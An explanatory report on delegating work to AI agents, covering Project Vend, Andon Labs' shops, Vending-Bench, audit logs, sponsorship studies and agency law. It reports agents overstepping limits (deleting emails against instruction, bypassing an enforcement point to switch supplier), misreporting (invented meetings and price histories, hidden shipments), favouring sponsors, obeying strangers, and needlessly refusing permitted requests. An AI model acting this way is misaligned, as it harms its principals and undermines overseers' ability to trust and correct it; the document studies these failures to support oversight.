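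Real mistakes are seldom independent. An agent that misreads one supplier's invoice will probably misread the next one from that supplier. It could average 1.5 breaches a month by committing 30 in one month out of 20 and none in the other 19. The firm would then have a 5% chance of at least one breach in a given month instead of 78%, but the bad month would be much worse. Quotas limit the damage in such a month.

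### Long tasks are less reliable than they look

METR, which evaluates AI systems, rates models by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by how long the tasks take skilled people. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way for an 80% success rate. In November 2025, METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at about 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 27 minutes.

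If the model had the same chance of failing in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. The measured figure was less than a third of that, so length was not the only reason it failed. Even with a constant risk of failure, the model would succeed 99% of the time only on tasks of about four minutes or less.

Newer models have longer horizons. In May 2026, METR estimated the horizon of an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, about the longest that METR's tasks can reliably measure. This is again a 50% figure, so a principal who relied on it to hand over a 16-hour job would be accepting an even chance of failure. The comparison has limits, because METR mostly uses software tasks and an agent that pays 50 invoices is doing 50 short tasks rather than one long one. The horizons are more relevant to work whose later steps depend on earlier ones,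 such as running a shop.

### The deleted inbox

The Meta researcher whose agent deleted her emails was Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. TechBriefly (2026) reports that she had asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to archive or delete and told it "don't action until I tell you to". The agent performed well for weeks on a test inbox where mistakes mattered little. When she connected it to her larger main inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down its processes by hand.

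Yue blamed context compaction, according to Particle.news' *Meta AI Safety Director Says OpenClaw Agent Deleted Hundreds of Emails*. She said her large inbox made the software condense the agent's older text, and her instruction to wait was lost. Her explanation fits the agent's weeks of good behaviour, since a small test inbox might never have triggered compaction, but it is still her own diagnosis. The agent later acknowledged breaking her instruction and apologised, but a model can write an apology without any record of what caused the mistake.

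An enforcement point that required confirmation for every deletion would have kept working after the compaction. If the enforcement point had run somewhere other than the Mac mini, she could also have revoked the agent's authority from her phone.

Agents can also fail over long runs for reasons other than lost instructions. *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) had models run a simulated vending machine, ordering stock, setting prices and paying daily fees. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs, but every model had runs that failed after it misread a delivery schedule, forgot an order or got stuck in a loop of irrelevant text. These failures had no clear connection with when the model's context window (the text it can read at once) filled up, so a larger window would probably not have prevented them.

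### Project Vend

Lukas Petersson co-founded Andon Labs, a company that tests agents by giving them businesses to run. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the two companies put a Claude model nicknamed Claudius in charge of a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack, while Andon Labs' staff filled the shelves.

The first phase used Claude Sonnet 3.7, and the shop lost money. Anthropic reports that when a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and offered Anthropic employees a 25% discount, although they made up nearly all its customers. When one of them pointed this out, Claudius announced that it would stop issuing discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

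In the second phase, Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and gave Claudius better tools, including a stock list that always showed what each item had cost. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. According to Anthropic, one of the most effective changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as researching the price and delivery time before giving a quote. The shops still needed a lot of human help, and staff could still talk Claudius into bad deals. Anthropic withheld access to a payment interface, so Claudius had to check with a human before every purchase.

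### The latest simulated results

The current version of the benchmark, Vending-Bench 2, gives a model $500 and one simulated year to make as much money as it can. It adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports these averages over six runs per model.

| Model | Average final balance | Share of the estimated human result |
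|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | 25% |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 23% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 15% |

All five made a good profit on average. The last column compares each balance with the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy could earn, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*. That estimate does not come from people playing the game. Claude Opus 5.5 made less than the older Opus 5, which is a reason to check an agent again after its provider upgrades the model.

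A simulation may not predict how a model would treat real customers. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs warned that models behave differently in simulations. It gave the example of Claude Fable 5, which reasoned that it could skip a payment because the customers were simulated.

### A real shop in San Francisco

Andon Market is a shop run by an AI agent called Luna. It opened in April 2026 and has real customers, staff and rent. Andon Labs signed a three-year lease, gave Luna $100,000 and a corporate card, and told it to open a shop and make a profit (Stan, 2026, *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*). Luna chooses the stock, sets the prices and schedules the staff. Andon Labs formally employs the workers and guarantees their pay.

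The shop has lost money, but reports disagree on how much. Entrepreneur's *They Gave an AI Bot a Storefront, 3 Employees and $100,000*, which draws on a New York Times report, put the loss at $62,000 after four months. etailment's *KI-Agentin Luna* (2026) reports that just over $60,000 remained after five months, implying a loss of about $40,000. It puts revenue and AI fees at about $20,000 each, so they roughly cancel out. Five months' rent at $7,500 a month would then account for nearly all of the smaller loss, leaving almost nothing for stock and wages. The larger loss is therefore more plausible, unless Andon Labs pays some of the costs separately.

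Some of Luna's decisions help explain the losses. It charged $48 for a book that normally sells for $25, and it ordered too many candles (Bloomberg, *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles*, 2026). Luna also approved every request for time off, even when this left the shop without staff and forced it to close.

Luna was just as slow to deal with lateness. It had written an attendance policy but lost track of it, and one employee then arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Andon Labs eventually told Luna to search its memory for the policy and consider whether the employee was still suitable. Luna recommended dismissal, and people at the company reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Petersson said agents often fail to act without a direct prompt, according to The Free Press Journal's *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*.

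Andon Labs has since let agents start their own businesses. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists several that have lost money, including a service for printing funeral programmes that had made two sales and lost $503.

### Failures of competence and of mandate

An AI agent can do a permitted job badly, which would breach a human agent's duty of care, or do something it had no authority to do, which would breach the duty of obedience.

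| What happened | Type of failure | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claudius sold metal cubes below cost | Competence | It was free to set prices and set them badly |
| Luna approved time off that closed the shop | Competence | It was in charge of the rota |
| Luna lost track of its attendance policy | Competence | It could have acted on the lateness and did not |
| Claudius tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour | Mandate | It had no authority to hire anyone, and the wage was below California's minimum |
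| OpenClaw deleted Yue's emails | Mandate | She had told it to wait |
| Claudius and its manager agent planned to fix the price of onions months ahead | Both | A US law of 1958 bans such contracts, and neither agent noticed |

Luna's failure to make a profit belongs with the failures of competence, because missing a goal is different from breaking a limit.

Most of the shops' losses came from permitted decisions, which an enforcement point would have allowed. It could easily have blocked the deletions, and it could have stopped Claudius from hiring anyone if hiring had required a tool call. etailment reports that Andon Labs had to intervene several times because Luna did not reliably follow employment law, and few of those rules would fit into a list of permitted tools and amounts. Someone therefore has to check completed work as well.

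### Comparing results with an outside record

The householder's best check is her bank statement, because the agent can't edit it. She should download it from the bank herself and compare it with the enforcement point's log. If a payment appears only on the statement, the agent or a thief may have bypassed the enforcement point. If it appears only in the log, it may have failed or still be pending. A program can match the two records and show her only the differences.

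A bank statement doesn't show bills that the agent failed to pay, but her suppliers' accounts show what she owes. The statement also doesn't show whether the electricity company misread her meter, so she has to check the meter itself. If the agent has replaced her home insurance, she needs the insurer to confirm that the policy is in force, because a payment alone doesn't prove that she is covered.

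Checking only the result can also reward bad conduct. Vending-Bench 2 scores a model on its bank balance, and GPT-6 Sol came second, but Andon Labs found that it kept goods it had not paid for. Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories and misled suppliers about agreed terms, while Grok 4.7 made a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An owner who looked only at the balance would miss all of this, so someone also has to read a sample of the messages. Separate tests are needed to check whether an agent favours its provider over its principal.

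### Why the agent's own report is weak evidence

The agent's own account of its work is easier to get but less reliable, because the model that made a mistake also writes the report, often from the same incomplete information. During the first phase of Project Vend, Claudius told customers to send money to a payment account that it had made up. It also invented a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee called Sarah. Later, its internal notes described a meeting with Anthropic's security team that never took place, which would have misled anyone who used the notes to check its work. In some runs of Liu and colleagues' tests, described earlier, an agent acted and then claimed to have held back.

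A report can also be accurate but misleading. *On Running a Real Business*, Luna's account of its first 13 days, mentions growing revenue, deals with local artists and a new book club. All of this may be true, but revenue can grow while a shop loses money, so the owner would learn more from the bank balance.

Adding another agent as a supervisor helps less than it might seem. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager agent called Seymour Cash. Cash rejected over 100 requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic concluded that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots because both used the same underlying model. A supervisor built on a different model might notice more, but it should still check invoices and bank records rather than rely on the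 other agent's reports.

The agent's report is still useful as an index. If it gives the invoice number and bank reference for each payment, a person can check the payment in seconds.

### A log that reveals later edits

Enforcement logs are better evidence than an agent's report, provided nobody can rewrite them unnoticed. *Mandato* links the records in its log through hashes, the short codes computed from a document's contents. The code for record i is

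hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁ ‖ rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the content of the record, hᵢ₋₁ is the previous record's code, ‖ joins the two, and H is the function that computes the code. Each code therefore depends on every earlier record. Suppose someone changes the electricity payment in the table from €142 to €124. The codes are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Record | Original contents | Original code | Code after the edit |
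|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 December, water, €38, permitted | a41f | a41f |
| 2 | 9 December, electricity, €142, permitted | 7c02 | e9b5 |
| 3 | 16 December, change of supplier, sent to the householder | 15d8 | 3f60 |

If the editor changes only the amount, record 2 no longer matches its code. Recalculating that code breaks the link to record 3. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every later code and produce a consistent forgery, so an outsider has to hold an earlier code for comparison. *Mandato*'s solution is to compute a single code for each batch of records at intervals and have an outside service timestamp it. If the service is qualified under EU law, courts presume the timestamped data is intact.

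Until the next timestamp, the operator can change or remove recent records without leaving evidence. With daily timestamps, up to a day's records are exposed. More frequent timestamps shorten this period but cost more.

Corrections go at the end of the log. If the householder later decides that a denied payment should have gone through, she can sign a record approving it, but the original denial stays in the log. The log can store a hash in place of a sensitive value such as an account number. She can reveal the number later, and anyone can check that it matches the hash.

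A perfect chain proves only that nobody has changed the records since the last timestamp. It cannot show whether an invoice was genuine or a purchase was sensible. The log will also omit any payment the agent made through a browser that bypassed the enforcement point, and any bill the agent never tried to pay. *Mandato* describes a planned test of whether every call that reaches a tool server has a matching record, even after crashes.

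### Sampling completed actions

Nobody at the firm has time to check all 1,500 of the invoice agent's actions each month, but the office manager could check 150 chosen at random. If 30 of the 1,500 were wrong, her sample would have about a 96% chance of including at least one. If only two were wrong, the chance would be 19%. Random sampling therefore finds common faults much more reliably than rare ones.

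At three minutes each, 150 checks take seven and a half hours. She could save time by checking every payment above €1,000, every first payment to a new supplier, and a smaller random sample of the rest. A program should choose the sample from the enforcement log. If the agent chose it, or supplied the list of actions, it could leave out its mistakes.

For each payment, she should compare the invoice with the order and the delivery record before she reads the agent's explanation, because a persuasive explanation could lead her to accept a payment the documents do not support.

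A sample of the agent's actions cannot include things it failed to do. Luna's polite replies to late employees, often some version of "no stress", might each have looked reasonable to a reviewer, but the attendance record showed the problem. To find similar omissions, the office manager could pick 20 invoices from the firm's incoming post and trace what the agent did with each.

### What 300 clean actions prove

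Suppose she checks 300 actions and finds no breach. The true rate may still be above zero, because a small sample can miss a rare fault. A simple calculation gives an upper limit. If the breach rate is p, the chance of seeing no breach in n independent actions is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that equal to 5% gives

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, if n checked actions include no breaches, the breach rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. For 300 actions the limit is 1%, because an agent with a 1% breach rate would get through 300 actions without a breach only about 5% of the time. At 1,500 actions a month, a 1% rate would mean 15 breaches a month. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 clean actions, or 60 days of the agent's work with every action checked. One breach in 300 would raise the upper limit to about 1.6%.

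The rule also assumes that she notices every breach she looks at. If she catches only 60% of them, the limit after 300 apparently clean actions is about 1.7%. Attempts that the enforcement point blocked should count as breaches, because they show how the agent behaves even though they did no harm.

Above all, the trials must resemble the work the agent will do. Yue's agent did well for weeks on a test inbox, then failed on a larger one, and she attributes the failure to the inbox's size. Similarly, three hundred successful payments of familiar bills are little evidence of how an agent will handle a forged one. The count of successful trials should also restart when the provider changes the model, because the earlier results came from a different system.

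### Renewing the mandate

Outcome checks and samples test the agent against the mandate, but the mandate can go out of date. *Giao quán cà phê cho "sếp AI"*, a report from the Vietnamese news site Kenh14, describes a Stockholm café that Andon Labs runs with an agent called Mona. In the summer, Mona stopped ordering pastries and other fresh food because unsold items were going to waste. In November the café still offered only a wrapped chocolate ball, and customers who came in for lunch were leaving. If the report is accurate, the decision had a sensible reason at the time, but nothing prompted Mona to reconsider it.

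An expiry date on the mandate forces the principal to review it and stops a forgotten agent from spending more. But bills go unpaid if she forgets to renew it. A reminder two weeks before the end date would help, and it should come from ordinary software so it does not depend on the agent's memory.

Rules that an agent makes for itself need review dates too. Luna forgot a policy it should have applied, and Mona kept one too long. Ordinary software could store these rules outside the model's context and present each one for review on a set date.

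When the householder's mandate ends on 28 February, she should see from the log which payments the rule denied, such as the insurer's €340 bill, and which grants the agent never used, so that she can amend the mandate before she signs it again. She should also see the results of her bank statement check and whether the provider wants to move the agent to a new model.

If the agent has paid five bills a month for three months without an error, she has only 15 payments to judge it by. By the rule of three, its error rate could still be as high as roughly 20%, so the clean record is weak evidence for raising the monthly quota.

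## Keeping the agent loyal to its principal

The office manager could not tell from a clean record whether her travel agent is working for her. Suppose she extends its mandate to hotels costing up to £200 a night. Two equally good hotels are on the same street, one charging £150 and the other £180. The agent books the £180 hotel, which pays the agent's provider a 10% commission. The enforcement point permits the booking, and the payment matches the invoice. Over 40 nights a year, the firm pays £1,200 more than it needs to, and the provider earns £720 in commission.

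Lowering the limit to £160 would not solve this, because the agent then couldn't book either hotel in weeks when both cost more. It also wouldn't help if both hotels charged the same price and the one paying the commission was worse.

### Self-dealing and capture

Cheong and colleagues distinguish two ways an agent can end up serving someone other than its principal. In provider self-dealing, the company behind the agent puts its own interests first. The provider might favour hotels that pay it, use customers' data to train other models, or quietly give lower-paying customers less computing power. In third-party capture, an outsider gets the agent to serve the outsider's interests without the principal or the provider knowing.

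A hotel could pay the provider a commission or hide a sentence in its web page instructing AI assistants to prefer it. Either way the firm would end up in the same hotel, but the two methods require different defences. Software that keeps instructions apart from data may stop the hidden sentence, but it does nothing about the commission because it treats the provider's instructions as trusted. A ban on commissions would not stop the hidden sentence.

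Self-dealing doesn't require a payment from outside. Genasci Smith and colleagues point to Amazon's shopping agent, which can buy goods from other websites while the customer stays in the Amazon app. Amazon has reasons to keep customers there, record what they buy from competitors and favour its advertisers, and it does not tell customers how the agent weighs Amazon's products against others. Amazon therefore has a motive to steer customers, but this doesn't show that its agent does so.

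Cheong and colleagues note that an AI agent cannot reliably verify who its user is, and that its training rewards it for responding to whatever instructions it reads. In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with agents that had email accounts, chat access, files and lasting memory. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners, and some disclosed sensitive information. The study was exploratory and reports eleven cases, so it shows that these failures happen but not how often.

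A stranger's request cannot expand an agent's signed mandate, but the agent could still use its existing permissions to benefit the stranger, for example by sending out the manager's travel dates.

### What models do when the provider has sponsors

*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from seven families as flight-booking assistants. When a customer asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheaper one or one that cost nearly twice as much from an airline that paid the booking company a commission. The system prompt encouraged the model to favour sponsoring airlines but did not require it. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and customer's apparent wealth. They chose the sponsoring airlines at random each time so that a model's brand preferences would not distort the results.

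Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. The table gives the averages for five of the models tested.

| Model | Recommended the expensive, sponsored flight |
|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 83% |
| Qwen 3 Next | 70% |
| GPT-5.1 | 50% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 28% |

Across all the models, customers who seemed well off got the sponsored recommendation 64.1% of the time, compared with 48.6% for those who seemed poor. When a customer asked to buy from a specific airline that was not a sponsor, every model suggested a sponsored alternative at least some of the time, and Grok 4.1 did so every time.

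A model that usually picked the cheaper flight could still fail to disclose a sponsorship. Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest rate in the table, but in Wu and colleagues' disclosure test it failed to disclose the sponsorship 98% of the time, and GPT-5.1 failed 89% of the time. In another scenario, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsor likely to harm the user, such as a predatory lender, in 71% of trials. The models rarely lied about facts, but some described the sponsored option in much more flattering terms.

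These models were responding to a hint from the company running them, so the study measures how readily models follow such hints. It doesn't show how many companies give them. The flights in the study also differed greatly in price, whereas a £30 difference between hotels would be harder for a customer to notice.

Customers may be able to protect themselves. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments on twelve models and found that adding about twenty words to the user's request removed the sponsorship effect in all of them, though it did not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products. The office manager could put a similar request in her agent's instructions. But nobody has shown that it would keep working for months, and she would not be there to read a comparison table when the agent books a room overnight.

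### A model told to be loyal

Greenwood (2026), in *Loyal Agent Evals*, tried the opposite instruction. In work commissioned by Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, he wrote a contract stating a provider's duties to its user and a separate file of spending limits and approved sellers. He put instructions based on both into the system prompt of GPT-4o mini, a small and fairly old model, and gave it 40 consumer requests and seven business ones.

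Seven simple programs checked the model's answers for specific behaviour, such as letting a commission influence a recommendation or offering a chance to confirm a purchase. A second model, GPT-4o, then compared each answer with a description of what a loyal agent should do, and gave the answer a score and a pass or fail.

In the April 2026 run, the model passed 33 of the 40 consumer scenarios and all seven business scenarios. Its seven failures were all needless refusals. When a user asked what a 2018 Honda Civic was worth, the model answered that it was authorised only to carry out transactions with certain sellers. It refused to suggest a restaurant for much the same reason. An agent told only to be careful may stay within its authority by doing very little.

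The results provide much less evidence about conflicts of interest, because only three of the 47 scenarios contained one that the scoring program could assess. The model passed all three, but a model that was disloyal 63% of the time would still pass all three about once in 20 attempts. One pass was for a list of recommended televisions that did not explicitly disclose the seller relationships it was supposed to mention. The perfect score for offering confirmation is inflated too, because it includes requests that involved no purchase.

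Greenwood acknowledges most of these limits. He tested written replies from a stand-in model, not the actions of a working agent, and he did not test prompt injection or long runs. He says the results do not certify any agent as loyal. He also corrected an earlier version of the scoring that counted scenarios with no conflict as passes.

The two studies used different models and tasks, so their rates are not comparable. Together, though, they suggest that a model's loyalty depends heavily on the instructions in the provider's prompt. The principal doesn't write that prompt and usually can't read it, so most remedies involve changing the provider's behavior or checking it from outside.

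### Disclosing the conflict

The simplest remedy is for the agent to disclose to the manager that the £180 hotel pays the agent's provider. Genasci Smith and colleagues argue that disclosure works only if customers have the time, attention and skill to evaluate it, and can go elsewhere if they dislike the terms. The manager may also never see the hotels the agent rejected.

*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) tested disclosure with 2,012 people, who each chose an e-book to receive using either a search engine or a conversational agent. The researchers had secretly made a random fifth of the books "sponsored". People using the search engine picked a sponsored book 22.4% of the time, barely more than the 20% expected by chance. When an agent promoted the sponsored books, people picked one 61.2% of the time. Adding a "Sponsored" label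 did not significantly reduce the agent's influence. When the researchers told the agent to hide its intentions, fewer than one in ten people detected the promotion. The stakes were low, and people might choose more carefully when £30 is at stake than when picking an e-book.

Disclosure is even weaker for an agent that works alone. The £180 room is within the limit, so the agent books it automatically, and the manager would learn about the commission only after the booking. She could ask for a rule requiring her confirmation for any booking that earns the provider money. But the enforcement point could apply that rule only if the provider reported its commissions truthfully. The confirmation request would also have to show her the £150 hotel, or she would have no reason to refuse.

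### Paying the provider only through the principal

A provider could follow agency law's rule against secret profits by accepting money only from its customers. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) applies a scheme from fiduciary law in which someone with a conflict of interest must eliminate it, neutralise it or stop acting for the client. For hotel bookings, this could mean refusing all commissions, passing them on to the firm, or no longer booking for clients whose interests conflict with the provider's. If the provider passed on the £18 commission, the £180 room would cost the firm £162. That is still £12 more than the other hotel, but the provider would no longer gain by choosing the more expensive room.

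Other ways of charging also create conflicts. A provider that charges a flat monthly fee keeps more money if the agent checks three booking sites instead of thirty. If the provider takes a share of the savings, it earns more when the agent books the cheapest non-refundable rooms, even for trips that are likely to change. Lange adds that a company has a conflict whenever it trains an assistant to raise engagement, retention or satisfaction scores. A subscription business has obvious reasons to do that, even if it never accepts a sponsor.

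The money could also go to the company that trains the agent's model. In *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, Stocker and Lehr (2025) use the term "shadow principals" for the developers, platforms and advertisers whose interests may influence an agent without the user's knowledge. They expect that advertisers may move their budgets from websites, which fewer people will visit, to AI development. A hotel chain might then pay the company that trains the model. The provider running the travel agent could refuse every commission and still sell a biased service without knowing it. The manager can't inspect either company's accounts, so she would need an auditor she trusted.

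Greenwood thinks providers could sell loyalty as a feature. Companies that make software for law firms already accept limited duties as the firms' agents, because lawyers must keep their clients' communications confidential. He suggests AI providers offer a similar "agency-grade" service at a higher price. Some businesses would probably pay for it, but households that couldn't would be left with the agents that sponsors pay for, even though these households can least afford to overpay.

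### A separate loyalty check

The Allodial Foundation, a new organisation working with the Future of Life Foundation, wants to separate the loyalty check from the model that does the work. Its proposed "fiduciary overlay" would be an independent service that reads a user's conversation with an AI system and warns her when the system seemed to be flattering her, had a conflict of interest, was overconfident or might be making something up. She would decide what to do. The foundation invited research proposals worth $50,000 each on how to detect these problems during a conversation, and planned to choose among them by 2 October. The overlay is still a proposal, and no results have appeared.

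The overlay is attractive because it doesn't rely on the main provider to police itself. It may also be able to spot flattery and overconfidence in the text, but it often can't spot a commission there. "This hotel is close to your meeting and has good reviews" reads the same whether or not the hotel pays a commission. To notice the problem, the overlay would have to see the full list of hotels the agent considered, or run its own search.

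If the overlay runs its own search, it is exposed to the same hidden instructions as the agent. If it uses the same underlying model, it may share the agent's blind spots, as the manager agent in Project Vend did. The company running it also needs a source of revenue. A warning during a conversation doesn't help a principal who is asleep. With an agent that runs continuously, the overlay would have to hold the booking until she answered, so its value would depend on how carefully she reviewed the cases it sent her.

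### Certification

The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports wants agents to be loyal by design. Its *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* treats the software and the organisation running it as one system, because software alone cannot take on a legal agent's obligations. The proposed guarantees therefore start with that organisation's rules and bylaws, and extend to how it handles data, instructions and payments. According to *A Trust Governance Layer for AI Agents*, Consumer Reports has also met with the GliaNet Alliance, which has a pledge for companies willing to act as fiduciaries, to discuss how to create market pressure for loyal agents.

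A pledge is easy to sign, so a certificate would need to be based on tests. A good test could adapt the method of Wu and colleagues. The tester would offer an agent the same hotels many times, change only which one paid the commission, and compare how often the agent booked a hotel when it paid and when it didn't. Suppose the agent booked a hotel in 45% of trials when the hotel paid nothing and in 70% when it paid. The 25-point difference would directly measure disloyalty, and the tester would not have to decide which hotel was better.

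To run this test on a commercial agent, the tester needs the provider's help to change the sponsor settings. The provider could supply a clean version for the test and a different one for customers, or change the system prompt a week later. A certificate should therefore name the version tested, and the certifier should compare the results with real bookings. A certifier that depends on fees from the providers it tests also has a reason to pass them.

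### Who owes the duty

Lange argues that the duty of loyalty falls on the company, not the software. He uses "developer" for whoever controls the relevant part of the system. The developer has continuing control over things that matter to the user, she can't protect herself from its choices, and she relies on it more over time. These facts alone do not make it a fiduciary, since an employer has similar power over an employee. In his view, the developer is a fiduciary because it has also undertaken to act for the user. An assistant designed for advice or support presents itself as on the user's side and invites her to rely on it. Lange says the law typically treats such an undertaking as binding even if the written terms deny it.

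The duty is stronger when the assistant handles sensitive matters, holds a lot of personal information and is built for long use. Lange thinks a general assistant that someone has used and customised for months already qualifies. The travel agent, with its standing mandate and access to the firm's calendar, probably would too.

On this account, a provider can breach its duty without harming anyone. If the provider adjusts the travel agent to favour hotels that pay it, and those hotels happen to be the best choice for every trip, the firm loses nothing, but Lange would still say that the provider wronged the firm. This may seem harsh on the provider, but it means the manager would not have to prove which hotel a loyal agent would have booked, which is very difficult when she never saw the alternatives. Marks similarly holds that it matters not only whether a system causes harm but also whether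 it wins trust and then betrays it. He places responsibility on the deployer that put the system in front of the user.

Cheong and colleagues object that agency law assumes one principal and one legal agent. An AI agent's behaviour depends on the company that trained the model, the company that hosts it, the developer that built the application and the user who writes the instructions. Each can steer the agent toward different goals, and the user has no contract with most of them. Cheong and colleagues conclude that such an agent cannot have the undivided loyalty that the law requires.

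Lange assigns duties according to control. A company that sets the training objectives owes loyalty in how it sets them, while one that decides on monitoring and updates owes care and good faith. If companies share control, they share the duties. This works well for the hotel commission, because an identifiable company took the money. It works less well if the agent prefers large hotel chains only because its training data mentioned them more often. Several companies contributed to that bias, perhaps without intending it or profiting from it, and the manager could not tell which of them to blame. Lange also leaves open who would owe the duty when people download a model and run it themselves.

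### Loyal but weaker agents

An agent can be entirely loyal and still get its principal a bad deal if the other side has a better agent. Stocker and Lehr ask whose bots will be better when buyers' and sellers' agents bargain, and worry about an arms race that favours those with more money and skill.

*Project Deal* (2026) tested this with 69 Anthropic employees in December 2025. Claude interviewed each of them about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each received an agent with $100 to spend. The agents bargained with one another without consulting anyone. Anthropic ran the market four times. In two runs everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, and in the other two each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Only one of the all-Opus runs led to real exchanges, with 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

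For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences are large given the median price of $12. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold the same bike to the same buyer for $38. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no significant difference, so people could not make up for a weaker model that way.

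Participants rated the fairness of their deals on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides. Deals made by Opus averaged 4.05 and those made by Haiku 4.06. Anthropic also asked people to rank their results from the four runs. Of the 28 who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results.

Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice their disadvantage. The fairness ratings support this, but the rankings are less clear. With only 28 people, at least 20 would have had to prefer Opus for a statistically significant result, so the study could easily have missed a moderate preference. Someone might also have ranked a Haiku run higher because they got an item they liked in it, even at a worse price. The participants were volunteers from Anthropic, which makes both models, and they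 mostly traded cheap goods with colleagues.

They also had more information than most principals will. They could compare four sets of results, while the office manager sees only the hotel that her agent booked. If her provider quietly moved her to a cheaper model, that would be a problem of loyalty as well as competence, and she would be unlikely to notice it from the bookings alone. She could occasionally give the same trip to an agent from another company, without letting it buy anything, and compare the prices.

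## Who answers when a mandate is broken

On 10 January the bills agent finds a cheaper electricity tariff. The householder's mandate requires her confirmation for a change of supplier, and the enforcement point would have held the request until she answered. But the agent also controls a browser logged in to her email, and it bypasses the enforcement point by applying on the new supplier's website. It ticks the form's box for people applying on someone else's behalf. The supplier accepts her for 12 months, with a €120 charge for leaving early, and arranges for the old supplier to close her account. She finds out on 31 January, when an unfamiliar bill arrives, and wants to return to her old supplier.

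The householder, the new supplier or the agent's provider could have to bear the €120. Most legal writing on such cases is American, so this example assumes that the law of a US state governs the contract, although the amounts stay in euros.

### If the agent were a person

Under agency law, a human agent has actual authority to do what the principal has told her to do, and whatever else she reasonably understands the instructions to include. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant whose boss tells her at 3 p.m. to get an urgent document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. She pays FedEx $150, although UPS charges $100 and the postal service $75. She probably had authority to do so, because her boss set a deadline but no price limit. An agent's reasonable choices under such open instructions bind the principal, even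 though he may later regret not being more specific.

The bookkeeper can't reasonably make that argument, because the mandate required confirmation before a change of supplier. If the householder had written only "get my bills down", the switch might well have been within the bookkeeper's authority, in which case the householder would bear the €120.

The supplier never saw the mandate, so what it could reasonably believe about the bookkeeper's authority also matters legally. Under the Restatement, a legal agent has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes the agent is authorised and that belief traces back to something the principal said or did. The bookkeeper's own assurance is not enough, so the ticked box proves little. But if the householder had let her sign two earlier contracts with the same supplier, the supplier could reasonably assume she was authorised to sign a third.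 The householder would then be bound by that contract despite having privately forbidden it.

Desai and Riedl explain that without protection for outsiders, principals could keep the contracts that turned out well and disown the rest, and nobody would dare deal with a legal agent. If electricity prices fell in February, for example, the householder would have a good reason to disown the switch by pointing out that she had never confirmed it. Protecting outsiders does seem hard on a principal who set a clear limit.

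She can also adopt the contract afterwards, which lawyers call ratification. She can do this by telling the supplier she is happy to stay, or by reading the terms and then continuing to use the electricity and pay the bills. Either way, the law treats the contract as if she had authorised it from the start. She has to know the important facts, so paying one bill before she learns of the €120 charge may not count. She also has to accept the whole contract, so she can't keep the low price while rejecting the charge. The signed approval she can add to *Mandato*'s log after a denied payment would be good evidence of ratification.

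The table shows who bears the €120 if the householder leaves, and what claim that person would have against a human bookkeeper.

| What the court finds | Who bears the €120 | Claim against a human bookkeeper |
|---|---|---|
| Actual authority | The householder | None, because the bookkeeper did as instructed |
| Apparent authority only | The householder | The householder can claim it back, because the bookkeeper disobeyed her |
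| Neither | The supplier, which cannot enforce the charge | The supplier can claim its loss, because the bookkeeper implied that she had authority |
| Ratification | The householder | Usually none, unless the householder accepted the contract only to avoid a loss |

With an AI agent, the claims in the last column have no obvious defendant. The software has no money, and the provider will probably disclaim responsibility for the software's mistakes in its terms of service.

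### Software as a tool

The Restatement says that a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent, and treats it as an instrument of the person who uses it. Kolt notes that only individuals, organisations, governments and other entities that can have rights and obligations can fill either role. A court can therefore apply the rules on authority to the bills agent only by analogy, or it can use the statutes on electronic transactions.

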